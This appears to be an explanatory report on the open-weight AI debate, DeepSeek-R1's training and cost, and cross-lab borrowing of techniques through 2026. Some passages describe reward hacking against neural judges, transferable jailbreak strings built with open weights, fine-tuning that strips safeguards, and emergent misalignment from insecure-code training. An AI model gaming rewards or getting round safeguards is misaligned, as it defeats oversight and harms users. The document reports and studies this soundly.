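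The two groups agreed more about the models of 2023 than their papers' titles suggest, and differed mainly over what to do when evidence is thin. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added risk before anyone treated open models as especially dangerous, and they counted the other group's analysis of cyber risk among the six incomplete studies. Seger and colleagues replied, in effect, that such evidence might come too late, because developers had often discovered what a model could do only after releasing it, and nobody can take back published weights.

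Seger's group has the better record on timing. They cited a warning from Anthropic that AI's contribution to biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become real within two to three years. About two years later, companies were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out such a contribution. This does not prove that a published model has helped anyone build a weapon, but the warning was roughly right about when the risk would become credible.

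### Ten small increases

By January 2025, there was broad agreement that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second report, a year later, kept the idea but warned that a series of increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. This further objection applies even if every developer measures marginal risk perfectly.

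If each new release raised the risk of some harm by 5% over its previous level, the risk would be about 63% higher after ten releases and more than double after fifteen. The developer of each release could still truthfully say that it had added only 5%. The figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure these risks to within 5%, but any steady percentage increase compounds in the same way.

The problem lies in the baseline against which an analyst compares a release. If the baseline is today's world, it rises with every release. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019, when it cited other groups' progress as a reason to publish a larger version of GPT-2. Closed models also raise the baseline. If a closed developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the open model that follows adds less risk than it otherwise would, and its developer has a stronger argument for publishing.

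One remedy is to measure the added risk of every release from the same fixed date and limit the total. The tenth developer would then be held responsible for risk the other nine had added, and developers in different countries would need to agree on both the date and the limit. Zhang notes that even a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

Supporters of marginal risk can reply that the baseline also includes defences, and that these improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues' procedure includes step 5. If new defences cut the risk by 3% between releases, ten releases raise it by about 20% instead of 63%. If they cut it by slightly less than 5%, it doesn't rise at all. AI contributes to some of these defences. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 a Google system that searches for software flaws reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting one.

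This is a good reply to anyone who only adds up the increases, but it is less convincing as a general reassurance, because defences improve at very different speeds. A software company can release a patch in days, while stockpiling vaccines takes much longer, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves saw no easy defence against sexual images made without consent. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against harms from AI, and judged known spending on them small compared with investment in AI. Whether the total risk rises therefore depends on the threat and needs to be checked repeatedly.

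### The US government's answer in July 2024

The US government had to take a position while this argument continued. A 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to advise the president on powerful models with widely available weights. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. The NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

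In the report's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* section, NTIA weighed three options for the government: restricting the publication of weights, continuously monitoring the models and building the capacity to respond, or accepting or actively promoting openness. NTIA chose the second and advised against restrictions for the time being.

The report proposed that the government start by collecting evidence. The government would encourage standards and support research, and could compel developers to submit to audits and disclose information where appropriate, according to the Benton Institute's summary. Officials would then evaluate the evidence and prepare policy actions for different risk scenarios.

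NTIA based its position partly on the benefits of open weights. It said in its fact sheet that they made AI tools more widely available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. The rest of its argument was about uncertainty. In passages quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency said that the models' capabilities were hard to predict from current evidence and that, even with perfect predictions, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult." It admitted that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

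That position was reasonable in July 2024, when the best evidence of serious marginal risk concerned sexual images and open models were still well behind closed ones. But, as Seger and colleagues would have recognised, monitoring can reveal that a published model is dangerous only after people have copies. To prevent the harm, officials would have to spot the danger before release, perhaps in a closed model that reached the same ability first, and have the power to stop the open release. Two years after the NTIA report, Zhang found that governments had recognised restricting the publication of weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but still had no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

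## DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of reasoning models, September 2024 to spring 2025

By December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already moved on to another kind of model. Its o1, announced on 12 September, writes out a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps of a solution) before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics, and a paper on how to train such a model.

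### What o1 showed and what OpenAI hid

The best-known results in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) came from AIME, a hard math exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 questions. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. o1-preview, the version available to customers at launch, solved 44.6%. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, saw major trade-offs in cost and performance rather than a simple step up from GPT-4o.

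Rivals probably learned more from two charts in OpenAI's announcement than from the scores. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model thought longer about each question. The computing axes were logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computing power. Still, other developers now knew that the approach worked and kept working at larger scale, which was useful to know when deciding where to spend a research budget.

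OpenAI did not publish o1's size, its training questions or how it calculated rewards. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. This was partly for safety, because OpenAI hoped to monitor the hidden text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make that text presentable. It did not want to show users these unfiltered thoughts, and it also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding them. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered.

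Rivals therefore knew what performance to aim for but not how to achieve it. Alibaba got partway there in November 2024 with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that scored 50% on the same exam in DeepSeek's later tests. DeepSeek had the advantage of starting from a much larger model.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that a router scores each token against 256 small networks, the experts, and sends it to the best eight, so only about one-eighteenth of the model is used for that token. Running V3 still takes enough memory for all 671 billion parameters, but the amount of calculation is closer to that of a far smaller model.

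In such designs, the router may keep choosing the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler correction, in which each expert has an adjustable number that DeepSeek lowers when the expert is overused and raises when it is underused. The number affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

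A second saving came from the model's attention memory. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token and uses them to write the next one, so this memory grows with the length of the text. V3 compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list and rebuilds them when needed. DeepSeek had already used this method in V2, and it suited reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering.

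DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can make the rest lose most of their precision. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an outlier affected only its own group. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

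The chips also constrained DeepSeek, which used 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with US export controls. Moving data between experts on different machines took about as long as the calculations, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

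### What the $5.6 million figure counts

The report's estimate of V3's training cost became famous a month after DeepSeek published it. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
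| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The arithmetic is plausible. Pre-training would have kept all 2,048 chips busy for about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. A rental estimate also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the table does not list the cost of training that model.

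So the figure covers one successful training run, but many people compared it with American companies' entire spending on AI. It also excludes R1, which DeepSeek had not yet released. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the additional cost of R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. That includes $202,000 for an experimental model called R1-Zero, but again leaves out the V3 base model and earlier experiments.

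### R1-Zero and the automatic checking of answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test whether a base model could learn to reason without first training on worked examples. The usual method began with fine-tuning on such examples, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argued that human-written answers often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. The team instructed the V3 base model to put its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer, without telling it how to reason.

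Fixed rules determined the reward for each attempt. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the markers correctly. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge attempts, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

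Training that relies on automatic checking can only use problems that can be marked dependably. DeepSeek's data for this training included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It contained no mathematical proofs because DeepSeek had no dependable way to mark them.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), came from its own earlier work on mathematics, which it had published before o1 came out. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

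advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the difficulty of the question.

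| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, while a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect. This may help explain why DeepSeek needed a strong base model. Its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, but larger models did improve.

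The algorithm then changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two restraints keep the changes small. The first limits how much one update can gain from any answer. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm would stop rewarding further increases in a right answer's probability once that answer had become 1.2 times as likely as before. The second penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek periodically replaced with a newer one.

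An older algorithm called PPO uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially hard with a reasoning model, which may change its approach halfway through. GRPO saves memory and computing power by not using a second network. In a test by Guo and colleagues, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefits were these savings and needing less tuning.

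### What R1-Zero learned

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025 gives a final score of 77.9%. Both versions report a score of 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers to each question is used.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had asked the model to check its work. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. Answers that included checking were more often right, so they were rewarded more often.

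Some of this might have come from text by other reasoning models in the base model's training data, so DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without copying o1's reasoning, though it doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI models' outputs.

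### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in the same answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. So DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages.

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions. It took correct ones from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, used those as examples for a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the results.
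2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced performance.
3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of many problems and kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the whole set.
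4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules still marked the reasoning questions, while neural networks trained on preferences judged whether other answers were helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek used the preference judges last because a model can exploit them. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust enough to withstand a less reliable reward.

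The next table comes from the revised paper. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
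| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

R1-Zero had already made most of the gain in mathematics. The later training stages improved programming and ordinary conversation more than mathematics, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science.

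R1's lead over o1 on AIME 2024 amounts to less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam. DeepSeek had also used AIME to guide its development, and the 2024 questions were public before it finished collecting V3's training data. On the 2025 exam, which is a fairer test, R1 solved 75% of the questions and o1 solved 80%. R1 was also well behind o1 on factual knowledge. But it roughly matched o1 on problems with checkable answers about four months after OpenAI announced o1. By then OpenAI had moved ahead again. In December it had reported that its unreleased o3 model scored 96.7% on AIME 2024.

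### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek published R1 and R1-Zero under the MIT licence and let users see R1's full chain of thought. Its paper also described two methods that had failed. DeepSeek had tried rewarding each step of a solution separately, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was right. It had also tried tree search of the kind Google DeepMind used for Go, but generating text involves far more possible choices than a board game. Both methods had seemed plausible explanations of how o1 worked, so reporting the failures probably saved other groups some work.

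The company also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, above GPT-4o's 9.3%, though a model that small stores much less information about other subjects.

A comparison using Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model showed that copying a reasoning model was much easier than training one from scratch. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on examples made with R1. Gudibande and colleagues had found in 2023 that imitation mostly changed a model's style, but DeepSeek's data contained full, checked solutions, and the gain appeared on a test with right and wrong answers. Because reasoning could be copied this way, OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide o1's.

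DeepSeek also let scientists from outside the company examine its models before the *Nature* version was published. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* called this rare for an AI company. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) described R1 as "quite influential" among people working on reinforcement learning.

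DeepSeek ran a safety system on its own service, but the downloaded weights work without it. A list of keywords flagged risky conversations, and V3 then judged whether to retract the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this system made the service considerably safer, especially against attempts to trick the model, and recommends a similar one to anyone hosting the model. The revised paper also warns that further fine-tuning could undo the safeguards in the weights, as researchers had shown with Llama 2.

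### The response in early 2025

DeepSeek charged API customers $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1, and offered the model free in its app. By 27 January the app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Developers of closed models announced several changes over the next two weeks, but some were already planned.

| Date (2025) | Event | In place before R1 | Stated link to DeepSeek |
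|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion | V3 and its cost estimate had been public for a month | Nvidia praised R1 and said that running such models would take many of its chips |
| 29 January | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Amodei had argued for stronger controls in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January | The essay was an explicit reply to DeepSeek's releases |
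| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini, including to free users | OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned a launch around the end of January | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the free access on 23 January without giving a reason |
| 31 January | Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" over open models | OpenAI had no public plan for a new open-weight language model | Altman did not mention DeepSeek in that answer |
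| 6 February | ChatGPT began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning | ChatGPT already showed short summaries for o1 | Altman had given "credit to R1" for the change of mind |

DeepSeek was almost certainly the main cause of Nvidia's fall. Shares in other chipmakers and in companies that sell electricity to data centres also dropped sharply that day, which is consistent with investors suddenly expecting AI to need less hardware. R1 had come out the previous week and nothing technical had changed since, so the app's popularity and the press coverage of the $5.6 million figure probably set off the selling.

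Investors seem to have been wrong to conclude that cheaper training would mean fewer chips, because reasoning models use a lot of computing power every time they answer. On a set of 366 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens. R1 solved 61.8% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the day after they fell, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

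Amodei made a related argument about training. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model like V3 at the end of 2024 was roughly in line with that trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He expected companies to spend any savings on training stronger models, so the number of chips available to Chinese developers would still matter. He thought DeepSeek's success made export controls more important.

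Anthropic stood to gain from controls that held back a competitor, and Amodei had held this view before R1, so the essay is poor evidence that DeepSeek changed anyone's mind. Its point about costs is still sound and fits the omissions DeepSeek had acknowledged. It is harder to tell whether the controls were working. DeepSeek had built V3 on chips designed to comply with them, so good engineering could make up for some of the restriction, but it is unclear how much further the company would have got with better hardware.

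R1 clearly did not influence o3-mini itself or its launch date. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that the model was finished and would ship in about two weeks. R1 probably did influence the decision to give free users access to o3-mini, though OpenAI might have planned that anyway for a small, cheap model. OpenAI had never offered free users a reasoning model, and Altman announced the change three days after DeepSeek began giving R1 away. On 27 January he also wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to the new competition, without saying which.

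The clearest effect was on what ChatGPT showed its users. In September, OpenAI had given reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, but now its chief executive credited DeepSeek with changing the company's mind. Google had shown the reasoning of an experimental Gemini model in December, so DeepSeek wasn't the only source of pressure. Even then, ChatGPT showed only a version of the chain of thought that a model had simplified and stripped of unsafe content. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said showing everything would make the model easier for competitors to distill.

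Altman made his remark about history in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, after a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. He said the company was discussing it, but that not everyone there agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. On 31 March, he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model, which became gpt-oss in August. DeepSeek had by then won worldwide attention by giving away R1, a model of the same kind, so it probably influenced the decision, though Altman's remark alone does not prove it.

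## Techniques that each side took from the other, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to build a model like o1, and it then published how it had built R1. Developers on both sides kept borrowing techniques from each other over the next two years, though they weren't equally frank about it. The table lists the best-documented cases. "Stated" means the adopter named what it took, "inferred" means the technique appears in the adopter's work without a stated source, and "alleged" means only the other side has said that the adopter took it.

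| Technique | Source | Adopter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback | Anthropic | DeepSeek, for V3 | Stated |
| Claude Code as a test program | Anthropic | Zhipu, for GLM-5.3 | Stated |
| Common format for calling tools | Anthropic | Moonshot, for Kimi K2.7-Code | Inferred |
| Training on closed models' answers | American closed developers | Chinese open developers | Alleged |
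| Kimi weights | Moonshot | Cursor, Cognition, Harvey | Stated |
| Reinforcement learning on groups of answers | DeepSeek and later researchers | Cursor | Stated |
| Software that moves tokens between experts | DeepSeek | Cursor, Microsoft | Stated |
| Short-range attention layers | Google's open-weight Gemma 3 | Microsoft | Stated |
| The Muon training algorithm | Open research | Cursor | Inferred |
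| Safety classifier that reads a written policy | OpenAI's internal tools | Anyone, through gpt-oss-safeguard | Stated |

### From closed developers to open models

OpenAI trained its early chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second network scores highly. Meta used the method for Llama 2. In 2022 Anthropic described a version called constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the comparing, using written principles. DeepSeek credited Anthropic's method in its report on V3. When no program could grade an answer, DeepSeek used V3's own votes on the answers as feedback.

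Coding agents spread in a different way. An agent needs a harness, a program that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and see the results so it can choose its next step. In August 2026, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tested its open-weight GLM-5.3 using Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic sells. According to footnotes in the model card, Zhipu used Claude Code for eight of the 16 tests in its results table. An Italian commentary, noze's *GLM-5.3*, took this as a sign of how far the harness has become part of the measurement. It wrongly said that Zhipu ran every test in Claude Code, since the DeepSWE test used a different harness.

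The choice of harness can change a score by several points. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 65.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a bug-fixing test in Cursor's harness, while Moonshot reported 73.0%. Zhipu therefore had good reason to test in a program that many programmers already use, and its choice does not show that it trained GLM-5.3 on Claude's answers.

Anthropic also published the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which a program lists its tools and the inputs each one needs, so that a model can call them. AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code* describes Moonshot's June 2026 coding model as built for this protocol. Moonshot's use of the protocol is hardly copying, because Anthropic wanted other companies to adopt it.

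### From open models to commercial products

Cursor, an American company, sells a code editor and its own coding models. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it tested possible base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It trained Kimi further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor. A Cursor executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot.

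Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. That put it between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Cursor drew the benchmark from its engineers' work, which is close to what it trained the model to do. The rise from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test, is better evidence of improvement.

The reinforcement learning used a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, with corrections that other researchers had published as Dr. GRPO. One correction removes the step that divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. That step exaggerates minor differences when every answer is right. Suppose seven of eight answers earn 1.00 and the eighth earns 0.98 for being slightly too long. With the division, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. Without it, the eighth gets −0.0175, whereas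 an only wrong answer would get −0.875.

Cursor also borrowed router replay, a fix for a problem in training mixture-of-experts models. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them handle numbers slightly differently, so they sometimes send the same token to different experts. Training then uses probabilities that don't match those of the model that wrote the answer. With router replay, the training software reuses the experts recorded when the answer was generated. Cursor added a check that discards implausible expert choices.

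Cursor moved tokens between chips with DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek had published. Microsoft adjusted a model's design to suit the same library. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains that DeepEP needs the list of numbers sent for each token to have a length divisible by 512. Microsoft therefore shortened the list from 3,328 numbers, its standard for a model of that size, to 3,072 (six times 512).

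Microsoft also took an attention pattern from Gemma 3. Five of every six attention layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole text. For a text of 256,000 tokens, this cuts attention memory to about 17% of what it would be if every layer attended to the whole text. Microsoft also compared DeepSeek's method of balancing load across experts with an ordinary penalty. The two worked about equally well when Microsoft measured load across the whole training batch, and it used the penalty. Microsoft says it did not distill anyone else's model, so a developer can use a rival's designs without training on its model's outputs.

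Some of the shared software came from university research, such as FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks to make better use of a chip's fastest memory. Microsoft uses it, and Cursor helped extend it to the attention sizes that DeepSeek's models need. The public version now includes that code, so open developers can use it too.

Harvey, an American legal AI company, spent about two months training Kimi K3 in roughly 1,750 simulated legal work settings. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completes nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original, according to *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua has a reason to promote Chinese models, but the article relies on technical details that Harvey published.

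Some American developers publish their weights, so borrowing between US and Chinese labs is not always borrowing between closed and open ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building on Chinese models while American firms accuse Chinese ones of copying. Thinking Machines, a US company, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model and then published Inkling's weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Open developers also borrow from one another. Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 both reuse DeepSeek's expert design, according to LeMagIT's *LLM : la concurrence chinoise gagne du terrain*.

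### What closed developers leave out

Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 is detailed, but the company did not volunteer that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. When people asked Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, in autumn 2025 whether the first Composer started from an open model, Willison found the answers evasive. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed using it only after users spotted references to it. Moonshot did not object, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. Rush then thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

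In May, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi weights. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says Cursor trained them further with Muon, an algorithm Moonshot had used for Kimi K2, but does not say where Cursor got the idea. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so it may not need Moonshot's weights for long.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the closed developers whose borrowing would matter most, but none is listed as an adopter, and Google appears only as a source. OpenAI has kept the design of its main models secret since GPT-4. Its researchers can read DeepSeek's papers, and it would be surprising if they had never tried GRPO. But their silence doesn't show how much they have adopted, so the record probably undercounts what closed labs have taken from open ones, by an unknown amount. Open developers also have a reason to hide their borrowing, because training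 on a closed model's answers often breaks its owner's terms.

### Safety research on downloaded weights

In May 2024 Anthropic reported using a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a short list of active features drawn from a very long list. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark or a type of software bug. Training a sparse autoencoder requires recording the model's internal activity as it runs. An ordinary API doesn't allow that, so outsiders could not check the features Anthropic reported.

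Researchers soon applied the method to open models. Google DeepMind published hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models in July 2024, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained some on DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodfire's work as an example of the independent research that R1 made possible on a model near the frontier. In March 2025, Anthropic traced some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers, and two months later it helped publish tools for doing the same with small Gemma and Llama models.

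In 2023, researchers used open models built from LLaMA, such as Vicuna, to develop attack strings that also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. They needed the open models' weights to calculate which changes to a string would make a harmful answer more likely. Closed developers responded by blocking the particular strings the researchers had shown them, but had no general defence.

Other important findings were made through a fine-tuning API, without open weights. In February 2025, an outside team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI followed up in June with its own sparse autoencoders and found an internal pattern, associated with morally questionable characters, that was more active in the misaligned model. It proposed watching for such patterns as an early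 warning. Casper and colleagues also note that several studies of harmful fine-tuning used closed models' APIs.

There is less public evidence that interpretability work on open models has changed how closed labs test their own models. Anthropic has shared tools that let outsiders practise and check its methods, but sharing them doesn't show whether the outsiders' results affect decisions about Claude.

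### Open safety classifiers

In October 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight version of one of its internal safety tools. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two models that work like Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses to check outputs from systems such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora 2. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, from ROOST, a nonprofit that worked on the release, calls Safety Reasoner a core component of OpenAI's safety systems.

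An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels, so changing a rule means retraining it. The operator of gpt-oss-safeguard gives it a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about cheating and revise it the same day. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

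On OpenAI's internal test, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. An answer counted only if it was right under several policies at once, which helps explain the low scores. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The reasoning is also slow and expensive. In some launches OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on it, even though small, fast classifiers first pick out the content that needs closer review. A small company hosting an open model would have to build a similar first stage or pay to run the model on everything.

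Discord and other organisations tested early versions, and OpenAI asked for more feedback. This feedback could eventually improve OpenAI's own tools, but the announcement reports no change to Safety Reasoner. In 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against plain-language rules. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such tools help only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

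A company building on open weights can also retrain the model itself. Cognition (2026), the maker of the Devin coding agent, found that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition trained SWE-1.7, its own K2.7-based model, to behave more like American models. It reported that in one surveillance scenario, Kimi complied in all eight trials and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. This was a small test run by the company selling the model. The extra training protects only people affected by Cognition's product, because anyone who downloads Kimi still gets Moonshot's original version.

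### Do open weights speed up safety more than capability?

Access to weights clearly helps safety researchers, but the commercial record of 2026 makes it hard to believe some open-model supporters' claim that it speeds up safety research more than capability. Between March and August, Cursor, Cognition and Harvey all announced models built on Moonshot's weights, and Cursor and Harvey reported large gains in ability. Cognition also offered open models in Devin without building its own on top. GLM-5.2 scored 43.0% and Kimi K2.7 scored 39.5% on Cognition's coding test, close to GPT-5.5's 44.8%, according to the company's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026).

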